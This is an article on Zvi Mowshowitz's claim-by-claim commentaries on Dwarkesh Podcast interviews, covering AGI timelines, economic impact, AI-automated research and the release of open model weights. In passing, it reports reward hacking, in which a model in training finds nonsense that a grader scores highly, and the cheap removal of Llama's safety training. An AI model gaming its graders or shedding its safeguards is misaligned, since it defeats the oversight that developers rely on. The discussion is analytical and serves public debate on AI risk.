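# Zvi Mowshowitz's annotated responses to the Dwarkesh Podcast, 2023 to 2025

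## What the posts are and how they work

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter mostly about artificial intelligence. Since 2023 he has repeatedly summarised long interviews from the Dwarkesh Podcast claim by claim, with his own comment under each claim. Some of these annotated responses run to many thousands of words.

Mowshowitz had earlier careers in the card game Magic, professional gambling and equities trading, which he discusses in *Bet on it*, an interview on the podcast Complex Systems. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, introduced him as someone who had spent "as much time as literally anyone in the world" tracking AI over the previous two years. He thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, and many of his comments in the posts take this view for granted. In the 80,000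 Hours interview, he urged people who share the worry not to take jobs at OpenAI or DeepMind that push the technology forward.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, interviews AI researchers and executives, as well as economists and historians, often for two hours or more. In a progress update on the podcast, he said he does one interview every other week. He also argues for his own views, as in a June 2025 essay where he wrote that human-level AI is not imminent, and Mowshowitz's comments often criticize him as much as the guest.

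The posts appear on Substack, which hosts the newsletter, and on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members have long argued about AI risk. The two versions do not always match. A reader of *Zuckerberg's Dystopian AI Vision* on LessWrong pointed out that the last section of the Substack original seemed to be missing, and pasted it into the comments.

### Terms

Guests use some central terms differently, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, uses a strict definition, under which AGI can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. Mowshowitz suspected that John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, meant something much weaker. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. A person's timeline is their estimate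 of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. Continual learning means that an AI learns from experience while in use and retains what it learns, as a person does on the job. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the economy after its invention.

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. A company that releases open weights publishes those numbers so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

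Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Much of it currently happens in post-training, the stage that turns a model that has learned from raw text into a useful assistant. Instrumental convergence is the tendency for the same means to be useful for very different goals. For example, an AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to make money would both do better with more resources and worse if somebody switched them off.

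### The format

Mowshowitz explains his format in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, his June 2024 response to a former OpenAI researcher. Unindented items describe what the speakers said. Indented items, at any depth, are his own commentary unless he labels them otherwise. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, from October 2025, adds that quotation marks mean a direct quote and everything else is paraphrase. Two posts from 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* and *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, also warn that "some points are dropped". Readers can therefore tell who is speaking, but they can't tell from the post alone which of the guest's points Mowshowitz left out.

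The layout took a while to settle. In *On Dwarkesh's 3rd Podcast With Tyler Cowen*, from February 2024, Mowshowitz wrote most of the notes as he listened, and summary and comment often share a paragraph. By the Schulman post that May, he had separated the two and moved his overall verdict to the top. The 2024 posts give timestamps. The Karpathy post uses YouTube's section titles instead because, he says, the transcript makes things easy enough to find. The titles are less precise than timestamps, since the interview lasts almost two and a half hours and has nine titled sections, so a title narrows the search to about a quarter of an hour.

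Mowshowitz also reorders and revises his material. For the Aschenbrenner episode, he put the sections purely about AI first and held back the part about events at OpenAI to cover separately. In *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*, he revised his interview notes after studying Meta's new model because he valued readability over preserving his original notes, so they mix his first reactions with what he learned later.

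### An example: the "cognitive core"

One exchange from the Karpathy post illustrates the method. Karpathy distinguishes the knowledge a language model gets from its training data from the intelligence it gets, and he would like models to have less of the knowledge. He argues that models rely on what they have memorised, which is part of why AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) do badly on anything unlike what already exists on the internet. He wants a "cognitive core", a model of about a billion parameters with most of the memorised knowledge removed. For comparison, Patel's example of an ordinary large model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments).

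Karpathy has several reasons for favouring a small core. Young children learn very well, especially languages, but remember particular facts and events badly, which suggests to him that memorising can be a distraction. Most text on the internet is also junk, such as stock tickers, that nobody should want a model to store. When Patel asks why the core shouldn't be even smaller, Karpathy answers that it probably needs a billion "knobs" (parameters), and that he is already a contrarian for going that low.

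Mowshowitz agrees that carrying unneeded facts uses computing power, so for many tasks the best model is the one with the least knowledge that will do. But he disagrees that knowledge gets in the way of thinking. He says a version of himself who was equally clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb". He also doubts the evidence from children, because adults learn harder things, evolution has partly built in what children learn fastest, and children spend an enormous number of hours learning. He is unsure about the junk text, but reasons that it probably helps, since developers could easily filter it out. People with near-perfect memories make him somewhat less sure of his view, since they can struggle to pick out what is worth remembering. He still flatly predicts that the hypothesis is wrong, because "knowledge and access to diverse context is integral to thinking", though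 a billion parameters might be enough for simple jobs on a phone.

Neither man cites an experiment, so both are relying on intuition. Mowshowitz's side is weaker if the small model can look facts up when it needs them, since it would still have access to diverse context. His bullets don't make clear whether Karpathy had such a model in mind. Mowshowitz also doesn't address Karpathy's best evidence as part of this argument, because it comes in a different section, where Karpathy describes writing nanochat, a small working copy of ChatGPT. Karpathy had written his own version of a standard component, and the AI coding assistants kept trying to put the standard one back. That looks very much like memorised knowledge getting in the way. Mowshowitz agrees there that he has seen the same thing, and that the models can't let an explicit correction override what they expect, but he never applies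 this to the argument about the core. Because he answers claims in the order they come up, an argument that a guest makes over an hour can end up split into separate, weaker pieces.

### Which interviews he answered

| Guest | Interview | Response | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 8 August 2023 | August 2023 | Inside a weekly newsletter, *AI #24* |
| Tyler Cowen, economist | Early 2024 | 4 February 2024 | Own post |
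| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | 18 April 2024 | 22 April 2024 | Own post, together with a review of Llama 3 |
| John Schulman, OpenAI | May 2024 | 21 May 2024 | Own post |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | June 2024 | 10 June 2024 | Own post |
| Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, AI researchers | 2024 and 2025 | None found | – |
| Mark Zuckerberg, second interview | 29 April 2025 | 2025 | Probably *Zuckerberg's Dystopian AI Vision* |
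| Andrej Karpathy | 17 October 2025 | October 2025 | Own post |
| Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence | 25 November 2025 | About 4 December 2025 | Own post, with a section on Patel's own views |

Mowshowitz covered *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* in a weekly issue of his newsletter instead of a separate post. Patel released it in a week with so many notable interviews that Mowshowitz subtitled the issue "Week of the Podcast". The post listed for the second Zuckerberg interview is matched to it by subject matter. The post attacks Meta's plans for AI friends and therapists, and Patel lists a section of the interview on AI friends, therapists and girlfriends. Mowshowitz seems never to have given Douglas and Bricken their own post, though he may have mentioned them in a weekly issue.

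### Cowen's reaction

Cowen teaches economics and co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. His third appearance on the podcast was officially about his book on the greatest economists, but much of it was about AI. Mowshowitz divided the episode into three conversations. He enjoyed the one about economists, and he broadly agreed with Cowen in the one about a future where AI stays within the human range and works as a tool. He disagreed with Cowen in the third, about AI that goes beyond that range.

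Cowen doubts that it will go far beyond. He suspects that scaling up models will bring smaller and smaller gains, because "maybe the universe is not that legible", and he finds decades of 10% economic growth implausible. He also thinks some country will build powerful AI whatever anyone else does, so safety can only come from a dominant power that stays good, which he admits is a fraught hope. Mowshowitz replies that Cowen keeps assuming a normal world and reasoning backwards from it. Cowen expects AI systems to trade among themselves, in their own markets and perhaps their own currency, and Mowshowitz asks what happens to people after that. He agrees that 10% growth would be unlikely to last for decades, but because it would speed up unless it hit a wall or ended in catastrophe. He adds that China has grown at about 9% a year since 1978. Poorer countries can grow fast by copying richer ones,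 so the comparison supports him only if AI opens up a similar gap to close, as he suggests it would.

The quarrel was over whether Cowen had misread Mowshowitz. On the podcast, Cowen said that Mowshowitz and others had taken China's draft AI rules as a sign that China would not compete and that America could shut AI down. Mowshowitz reprinted the tweet he thought Cowen meant, from April 2023. In it, he mocked people who said that any pause or regulation would mean losing to China, just as China was proposing strict rules of its own. He says he meant that America could afford reasonable regulation, and could pause the largest training runs for a while without giving up its lead. He had not claimed that America could stop for good without an international agreement. The tweet supports him on that point, but it does mention pausing, so Cowen's description had some basis.

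The second complaint concerned a tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, which said that an AI could read the whole legal code and threaten to enforce it. Cowen thought this showed naivety about how slowly courts move. Mowshowitz said the tweet was a joke about the legal system being so broken that enforcing all of it would be a disaster. He also recalled that Cowen had once emailed him a warning about caricaturing opponents, and said the warning had been fair.

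Cowen linked to the post in Marginal Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz covers my podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*. He called it "very long, very detailed, and very good", and generously excerpted the passage in which Mowshowitz says he finds the misreadings "extremely frustrating". His reply there went no further, and he neither defended nor withdrew his reading of the tweet.

### Strengths and limits of the form

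The format's main advantage is that readers can check it, because each comment responds to a particular claim that they can find in a public recording. Someone who thinks Mowshowitz has been unfair to Karpathy can listen to what Karpathy said. This is much harder to check in an essay that criticizes a person's general outlook.

Mowshowitz can't ask the guests follow-up questions. When Karpathy explains why models learn badly from text they have written themselves, Mowshowitz wishes the answer had been five minutes longer, "or maybe 50", and an interviewer could have asked for more. Schulman recorded his interview while he was in charge of post-training at OpenAI, which then made him head of alignment. Mowshowitz searched the interview for signs of how Schulman would do the new job.

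Some of the comments can't be checked. Mowshowitz answers several of the technical difficulties Karpathy raises with "skill issue", meaning that people have not tried hard or cleverly enough. He says he can see ways to make models learn from less data but won't write them down, and at one point he prints "[CENSORED]" in place of an idea. He may have good reasons for keeping quiet, since he does not want to speed up AI development, but readers have no grounds for counting such remarks as rebuttals.

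A subtler risk is that Mowshowitz's paraphrases can change a guest's claim. He summarises Karpathy as saying that current models memorise too much, but his comment underneath turns this into the "idea that knowing things is a disadvantage", which is broader and easier to refute. The slip is small, and similar to the one he accused Cowen of making about China. The transcript is worth checking when a bullet has no quotation marks and the argument depends on the exact wording.

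## How soon AI will transform the economy

### Karpathy's case for a decade

Some people in the industry had called 2025 the year of AI agents. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel began by asking Karpathy why he preferred "the decade of agents". Karpathy said he used two coding agents, Claude and Codex, every day and found them extremely impressive, but he wouldn't hire them as interns. They weren't intelligent enough, were bad at operating a computer, and didn't remember what he told them. He thought it would take about ten years to fix all this. He acknowledged that this estimate was an intuition, based on some fifteen years of watching how AI predictions turned out.

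He uses sleep to explain why language models forget. People gather experience during the day, and at night some process distils it into the brain. Language models have no equivalent process. A model can use whatever is in its context window (the text it can process at once), but it starts each new session with the same weights.

Karpathy also thinks that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, is "terrible", though better than what came before. Suppose a model makes a hundred attempts at a maths problem and three of them reach the right answer. Training then strengthens every step in those three, including any that were wrong. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work produces a single signal at the end. A person would review the solution and work out which parts had helped. Developers can use a second model to grade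 the individual steps, but the model in training eventually finds nonsense that the grader scores highly.

His other reason for patience is the field's history. He once rebuilt a 1989 neural network for reading digits. Adding 33 years of better algorithms halved its errors, but to go further he needed ten times the data and much longer training. He concludes that data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve together, and he expects the next decade to go roughly like the last. He drew the same lesson from self-driving cars. He had a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo in about 2014, then spent five years leading Tesla's self-driving work and left with the job unfinished. He says that going from 99% reliability to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

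Mowshowitz thought a decade was "an eternity" to wait for useful agents. He found that timeline slow but less crazy for full AGI, and he suspected that Karpathy was asking so much of an agent that it would have to be AGI.

### Learning on the job

Patel had been arguing something related since mid-2025, that models were held back mainly by their lack of continual learning. A human employee becomes useful by picking up context and correcting mistakes over months. He told Karpathy that he had tried using models to rewrite transcripts and choose clips from them, with disappointing results. A friend, Andy Matuschak, had tried many ways to get them to write good flashcard questions and failed. Language models ought to be good at these tasks, since both the input and the output are text.

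Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, had taken the opposite view in May 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *How Does Claude 4 Think?*. They argued that white-collar work could be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because companies could collect data and train models one task at a time, and the work is valuable enough to justify the cost. Patel replied in his June 2025 essay that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear. He agreed that models could do many of the tasks, but he still paid people to do some of them because the models couldn't learn his preferences.

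Mowshowitz doesn't think continual learning is as distinct as Patel makes it out to be. He thinks the difference that matters is sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example. People need far fewer examples than models do. If a model learned as much from one correction as a person does, it would matter less whether the lesson was stored in its weights or in a file of notes. He also cites Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's suggestion that developers can in theory put everything a model needs into its context window.

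A reader objected in a comment on the post that notes are a poor substitute for skill. After a few tries, someone learning a video game stops thinking about how to jump over an enemy and builds on that skill, while a model relying on its context is like an amnesiac who consults a book before every decision. This is a good objection, and sample efficiency doesn't fully answer it, because a model could learn a lot from each example and still have no way to retain it.

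The argument resumed in early 2026, when Patel interviewed Amodei again and asked when AI would be able to do the job of a video editor, who needs about six months to learn an employer's tastes. Mowshowitz bet that a model available at the time could do most of the job's tasks if someone kept extensive notes and spent as much time teaching it as they would a new editor. Patel also said that models did a 7/10 job of picking clips, and Mowshowitz expected 9/10 reasonably soon. Patel was still unsatisfied that November. He says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but "can't be my video editor".

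### Amodei's forecast

In August 2023, Amodei told Patel that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated human even after an hour's conversation. In the 2026 interview, Patel judged that forecast basically accurate but was dissatisfied, because such a model still couldn't automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei answered that models were quickly learning to use computers. On OSWorld, a test of that ability, scores had risen from 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year.

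Mowshowitz judged the forecast's wording more strictly, since he finds it very easy to tell a model from a person, but he thought it was close in spirit because the model's conversation is at least as good on most topics. He also thought existing models could automate much white-collar work, measured by tasks rather than whole jobs. He expected that businesses, given ten years to adapt to the models of early 2026, would automate most of today's digital white-collar tasks. This claim is weaker than Douglas and Bricken's and allows twice as much time. It is also compatible with Patel's 25%, since a job can lose most of its present tasks and still exist.

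Amodei's better-known forecast, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, did worse. He said in 2026 that this had happened at Anthropic, but it wasn't yet true elsewhere. Mowshowitz called the prediction clearly wrong and said much of the error came from overestimating how quickly everyone else would adopt the tools.

Patel had called diffusion "cope", meaning an excuse for what the models can't do, and argued that adopting an AI is much easier than hiring a person. Mowshowitz said he had "basically never disagreed with a Dwarkesh take as much", because most people use a small fraction of what models can already do. He argued that if diffusion weren't a real barrier, AI's effect on the economy would stop growing almost as soon as new frontier models stopped being built, which hardly anybody expects.

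Mowshowitz agrees with Karpathy that businesses will be slow to use existing AI, but disagrees about how that slowness will affect growth once the models are much better.

### Would AGI show up in GDP?

Karpathy expects AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual growth that rich economies have seen for a long time. He looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and couldn't find it, because each spread so slowly that its effect averaged into the same curve. He sees AI as more of the same automation. He says an intelligence explosion has already been under way for decades and is "business as usual".

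Patel argued to Karpathy that AGI would speed up growth. Earlier inventions made workers more productive, he said, whereas AGI would be labour itself, as if 10 billion people had joined the economy, each able to start companies and invent things. He noted that growth rose from about 0.2% to 2% a year in the Industrial Revolution without any single invention causing it, and that places with many capable people and little capital, such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, have grown by more than 10% a year for decades. Karpathy replied that computers had also replaced human labour without changing the growth trend, and that Patel was assuming a sudden jump to a general human in a box. He was also suspicious of the records from before the Industrial Revolution. Patel's Asian examples have the same weakness as Mowshowitz's use of China, noted earlier, because those places were catching up with richer ones.

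Mowshowitz thinks Karpathy's predictions contradict each other. Karpathy says the curve will become "extremely vertical" and life will feel very foreign, yet growth will stay at 2%. Mowshowitz argues that a design for cheap fusion power would be enough to break the 2% trend, even if superintelligence produced nothing else.

They also disagree about how much of the economy AI could reach. Karpathy guesses that only 10 to 20% is pure knowledge work, the kind a person could do from home. Mowshowitz got an estimate from Claude Sonnet, an AI model, of 30 to 35% for pure knowledge work and 12 to 17% for purely manual work. He counted half of the mixed remainder as knowledge work, which brings the total to about 60% of tasks. He then assumed that knowledge tasks are worth twice as much as others, which raises their share to 75% of value (120 of 160 units, if 60 tasks are worth 2 units each and 40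 are worth 1).

To estimate AI's share, he used Karpathy's expectation that AI will at first handle 80% of the volume in a job. He assumed the 20% left to people would be worth more per task, so he credited AI with 60% of the value. That gives 60% of 75%, or 45% of all economic value.

Several of these steps are uncertain. The split of mixed jobs is a guess, and many of those jobs don't divide neatly. A nurse's notes are knowledge work, but automating them doesn't let a hospital run with half as many nurses. Karpathy offered the 80% figure for call centres and said that many jobs are much harder to automate. But a system that met his strict definition of AGI would do far more than 60% of knowledge work.

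A share of value also differs from a growth rate. For a rough conversion, suppose that AI does its share at almost no cost, the people it frees do the remaining work equally well, and the economy keeps producing the same mix of things. If AI does 45% of the work, people can put all their effort into the other 55%, and output can rise by 82% (1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.82).

| Assumption about knowledge work | Share of value | AI's share, at 60% of that | Possible rise in output | Same as 2% growth for |
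|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, low | 10% | 6% | 6% | 3 years |
| Karpathy, high | 20% | 12% | 14% | 6 years |
| Pure knowledge jobs only (a third of work, at double value) | 50% | 30% | 43% | 18 years |
| Mowshowitz, without double value | 60% | 36% | 56% | 23 years |
| Mowshowitz | 75% | 45% | 82% | 30 years |

Karpathy's numbers imply that AI could take over most knowledge work with little effect on the growth trend. Under Mowshowitz's, growth could stay near 2% only if the change took about thirty years and AI replaced every other source of growth. Spread over ten years, the change would add about 6 percentage points a year. The conversion overstates growth in one way, because displaced accountants wouldn't immediately become good plumbers. But if Patel is right, it greatly understates growth, because it leaves out everything that AI might invent. Mowshowitz adds that people would buy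 much more of whatever became nearly free, which would increase the real benefit. If prices fell faster than sales rose, however, those goods would make up a smaller share of measured GDP.

We can't judge the forecast from current GDP growth, because the forecast is about AGI, which by Karpathy's strict definition doesn't exist yet. Today's AI companies are also too small to have much effect on GDP. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion in 2024 to $9–10 billion in 2025, which is still only about 0.03% of a US economy of around $30 trillion. Two more years of tenfold growth would take it to about 3%, which would be easy to notice. Amodei expected that pace to start levelling off during 2026. But in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd found that growth in the combined revenue of frontier companies (without Google's Gemini) sped up from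 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026.

### Waymo's rides

Karpathy and Mowshowitz both used self-driving cars as an example of how AI spreads through the economy. Karpathy cited them as computers doing human labour while business carried on as usual. Mowshowitz agreed that they had spread slowly so far, but said they were growing exponentially and their impact had yet to be felt, like Covid-19 in January 2020. Waymo gave 100,000 rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. Mowshowitz cited a prediction market's estimate of about 500,000 a week by the end of 2025, and a projection of perhaps 1.5 million by the end of 2026.

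Waymo took eight months to go from 100,000 to 250,000 rides a week. At that growth rate it would reach about 2.5 million by the end of 2026, so the projection of 1.5 million already allowed for a slowdown. Even that would be only 1.5% of the roughly 100 million rideshare trips that Mowshowitz estimates Americans take each week. He therefore agrees with Karpathy that self-driving won't show up in GDP figures for now, though he thinks it already makes a difference in places such as San Francisco where Waymos are easy to get.

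Cars are also an unusually hard case, since Waymo has to buy vehicles and get permission city by city, and one bad mistake can kill someone. Software that does accounts can spread without these obstacles. Karpathy expects similarly slow progress in serious software because errors there can also do enormous damage, but the revenue figures suggest that customers are not waiting for near-perfect reliability.

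### When AI does the research

Mowshowitz objected to the ten-year figure mainly because Karpathy expected progress to continue at its past rate. AI was already speeding up AI research, he wrote, and investment was huge, so it was "rather crazy" to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble 2015 to 2025. He also doubted that all the ingredients of a model had to improve together. If developers had to use one ingredient from 2020, such as the network design, but had today's data and budgets, he argued, they could still build something much better than the models of 2020.

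Karpathy had found models of little use for writing nanochat. He told Patel that their weakness at code nobody had written before was part of why his timelines were longer, since AI research needs such code. Mowshowitz accepted this as relevant evidence for a slower path.

Patel debated this question at length with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in an August 2026 interview. Greenblatt argued that AI could automate AI research and so improve itself. Patel doubted that a model could learn to do what Henry Kissinger or Steve Jobs did without data from the world they worked in. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, Mowshowitz reads this as a general theory that AI can learn a skill only from many examples whose success someone can check, and can then do little beyond combining such skills. He thinks the theory doesn't describe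 even current models, so asking which skills will have data is the wrong question. One reader asked what checkable examples of today's abilities had existed before today's models. If models built those abilities out of simpler ones, it's unclear where that process has to stop.

Mowshowitz's view was much closer to Greenblatt's, and he was more worried. He argued that an AI doing research would by default work on whatever is easiest to measure, which would make existing problems worse. He also noticed that Patel was surprised several times during the conversation, and wrote that Patel was realising he had to update his views.

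Better evidence arrived in November. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period ended in the month of Karpathy's interview, so it's a good measure of the pace he was extrapolating from. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

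Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR thinks the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the central estimate supports Mowshowitz. If progress of every kind doubled in pace, Karpathy's ten years would become five, but METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and several of the abilities Karpathy lists as missing involve tasks without them.

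Patel changed his mind that same month. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR and Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. Progress in mathematics influenced him most, as models went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

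He accepts that models are better at solving well-defined problems than at finding deep new questions. This is a serious gap in mathematics, where the aim is understanding, but AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, which they can measure. Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty is in choosing a measure that a model can't game. Patel answered that researchers already have hard measures, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also pointed to a study he had paid for, which found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better network designs did. The improvements came mainly from filtering data and generating artificial data, which machine-learning researchers can do without experts from other fields.

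Patel has changed his mind less than it appears. He still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything and becomes good at tasks where success is easy to check. He now thinks AI research is one of those tasks, and that automating it would lead to AI that is good at the others. Mowshowitz had rejected Patel's premise, so they now expect something similar for different reasons. If checkable measures turn out to be a poor guide to general ability, Patel's new forecast fails, but Mowshowitz's main argument still holds.

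*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a discussion between Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait, and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%.

Mowshowitz had argued in the Karpathy post that forecasts like Erdil's should not reassure anyone. He complained that people hear AGI is ten years off and will arrive gradually, and conclude that life will stay normal and nobody will lose control. A slower path gives people more time to prepare, he argued, but leads to the same outcome. Karpathy himself told Patel that the most likely outcome is a gradual loss of both understanding and control as competing AI systems become more autonomous. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave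 different odds, but agreed that the situation is crazy enough on either view to need a sensible plan.

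## Whether to release model weights

### Zuckerberg's case

Mark Zuckerberg, like Karpathy, expects AI to arrive gradually, and his argument for open weights partly depends on that. He made the argument in Patel's April 2024 interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, which came out as Meta released two Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A third, with 405 billion, was still in training.

His main worry was that one actor would have a much stronger AI than everyone else. He said software has many undiscovered security holes, so a hacker who could go back a year or two with today's knowledge could break into almost anything. A very capable AI might find such holes by itself, which would give its owner the same advantage. He said he worried more about that owner being a hostile government or an untrustworthy company than about an AI system doing something bad.

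He modeled his remedy on open-source software. Many people examine the code, and when someone fixes a flaw, banks, hospitals and governments can all install the fix. He thought widely shared AI would make the world's systems more secure in the same way, and that attackers with a weaker AI would succeed less often against systems protected by a stronger one.

Zuckerberg expected energy limits to leave time for this. A big data centre in 2024 might draw 150 megawatts. Nobody had built a one-gigawatt centre, which would need the output of a sizeable nuclear plant, and getting permits and building power lines takes years. He therefore thought AI was unlikely to improve itself out of control.

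He also had business reasons for releasing the weights. Meta had once published its server designs, and he said it saved billions when suppliers standardised on them. He thought outsiders might likewise find cheaper ways to run Llama. He resented Apple's power to block features on the iPhone and didn't want an AI company to have similar power over Meta. But he admitted that the decision would be harder if the model itself became the product.

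Zuckerberg said Meta would not release a model if it had qualitatively new abilities and releasing it seemed irresponsible. Patel asked what abilities he meant. Zuckerberg said they were hard to list in advance, and that the decision would depend on whether Meta could mitigate the bad behaviour. Patel pointed out that anyone can retrain an open model to remove the mitigations, and imagined one that looks at a Petri dish and explains why a smallpox sample didn't grow. Zuckerberg agreed that this was an issue. He suggested leaving some knowledge out of the training data, and accepted that defence might not work as well against biological weapons as against hacking. Patel also wanted Meta to write down which abilities would rule out a release, as other labs had. Zuckerberg called this a fair point, but said Meta was focusing on present harms such as fraud and violence.

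### Mowshowitz's answer

Mowshowitz thought releasing the two smaller models was a reasonable business decision. He was worried about how Meta would decide on later ones.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix it or switch it off, but Meta can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Zuckerberg's proposal to decide case by case therefore works only if Meta notices every serious danger before release.

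Mowshowitz read Meta's documentation for Llama 3 as treating safety as a property of each deployment, judged by what its deployers intend. He thought instead that a model is as unsafe as the most dangerous thing it can do. People who use Llama in Meta's apps get Meta's filters, and developers who want a safe product can add their own. But anyone who doesn't want filters can retrain the model or download a version that somebody else has retrained, and he assumed Meta had no plan for those people. That July, he quoted Jeffrey Ladish as saying that his group, Palisade, could strip the 70B model's safety training in minutes for 50 cents.

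Mowshowitz and Zuckerberg would both release some models and hold back others. Mowshowitz concluded that "everyone sensible is at core talking price", meaning that they disagree about how capable an open model can be before it is too dangerous. He suspected that his threshold might not be far from Zuckerberg's, which was more reason for Meta to name its own.

This is Mowshowitz's best argument, and Zuckerberg had already conceded most of it. But he didn't name a capability either. He said he had been worried about Llama 4 since the time of Llama 2, but the version number turned out to be a poor guide. When the first Llama 4 models came out in 2025, the better-known one ranked 35th on a popular leaderboard.

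He also rejected the idea that sharing AI favours defenders. Meta can keep some spam and propaganda off its networks because its AI is better than the attackers', and it would lose that advantage if everybody had the same models. In his July post he added that Linux, the open-source operating system, is a misleading comparison. Linux users want their own machines to be secure, which helps everyone else, whereas some AI users want to use it in ways that others need protection from.

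These replies weaken Zuckerberg's hardening argument, but they don't resolve his worry about concentrated power. Mowshowitz accepts that risk. He wrote that people want a level playing field but also depend on America, its allies and certain companies staying ahead.

### The pandemic comparison

Mowshowitz compared the arrival of powerful open models to a pandemic. Society can let it spread and hope for the best, try to manage it as it spreads, or suppress it at the start. With Covid-19, he said, people found both letting it spread and suppressing it unacceptable, so they tried to manage it, and that went badly.

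Mowshowitz was answering Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who values openness. As Mowshowitz describes it, Critch's proposal is to make society safe against whatever released models can do, starting with controls on large amounts of computing power. Some people would still set AIs loose on purpose, but without big data centres those AIs could do only limited damage.

Mowshowitz replied that this was strictly harder than prevention. Governments would need all the controls required to stop anyone training and releasing dangerous models, plus others, because an AI shut out of data centres could spread across many small networked machines. He guessed that they would end up monitoring personal computers or even phones. He also used Zuckerberg's energy argument against him, saying that if AI needs enormous power supplies, preventing dangerous models is quite practical.

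His point about personal computers looks stronger now. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two desktop Macs. Guarding data centres wouldn't stop someone from running it at home. It would still limit how many copies they could run, so Critch's idea still has some value.

But prevention is easier only if it covers every country that can train such models. An American rule wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that now make the best open models. A worldwide rule would need an agreement and a way to enforce it, and Mowshowitz leaves that difficulty out of his comparison.

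He answered other defenders more briefly. In response to someone named Nora, he addressed the general argument that open models may make a problem worse, but closing them wouldn't solve it, so the problem is no reason to close them. Mowshowitz thought this was usually backwards. Until there is a real solution, he argued, anything that makes harm more difficult is worth having, because many people who could do damage never go to the trouble of working out how. That's right but incomplete, because the two sides also disagree about how much harder closing the models would make it to do damage.

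Ate-a-Pi, a Twitter commentator, thought giving Llama away would help Meta with moderation and hurt Character.AI, a chatbot company competing with Meta for people's attention. Mowshowitz answered that Character.AI could use Llama too, and that giving everyone better AI would make moderation far harder. His first point is convincing because Llama's licence charged only the largest companies.

### Llama 3 and the 405B model

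In April 2024, Mowshowitz predicted that nothing frightening would come of the 8B and 70B models, but he was a little less sure about the largest one. He put the chance that releasing it would be directly safe at between 99% and 99.9% compared with a world where nobody ever released an open model of GPT-4's class, and above 99.9% compared with one where other companies released similar models anyway.

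He expected China and its companies to be the most obvious winners from the largest model, along with America's other rivals and groups outside any government's control. They could ignore the model's licence and use it to train better models, while American companies would have to obey the licence.

Meta released the model that July as Llama-3.1-405B. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Mowshowitz judged it at least 99% likely to be safe enough, and good for the world, setting aside national security. He based this on experience with similar models because he didn't trust Meta's tests. Meta had found that the model gave attackers "insignificant uplift", or little extra help, with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz said the testers needed a version without safeguards, and ideally the chance to retrain it and add tools, since attackers would have both. He thought tests like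 Meta's would very probably miss a dangerous model.

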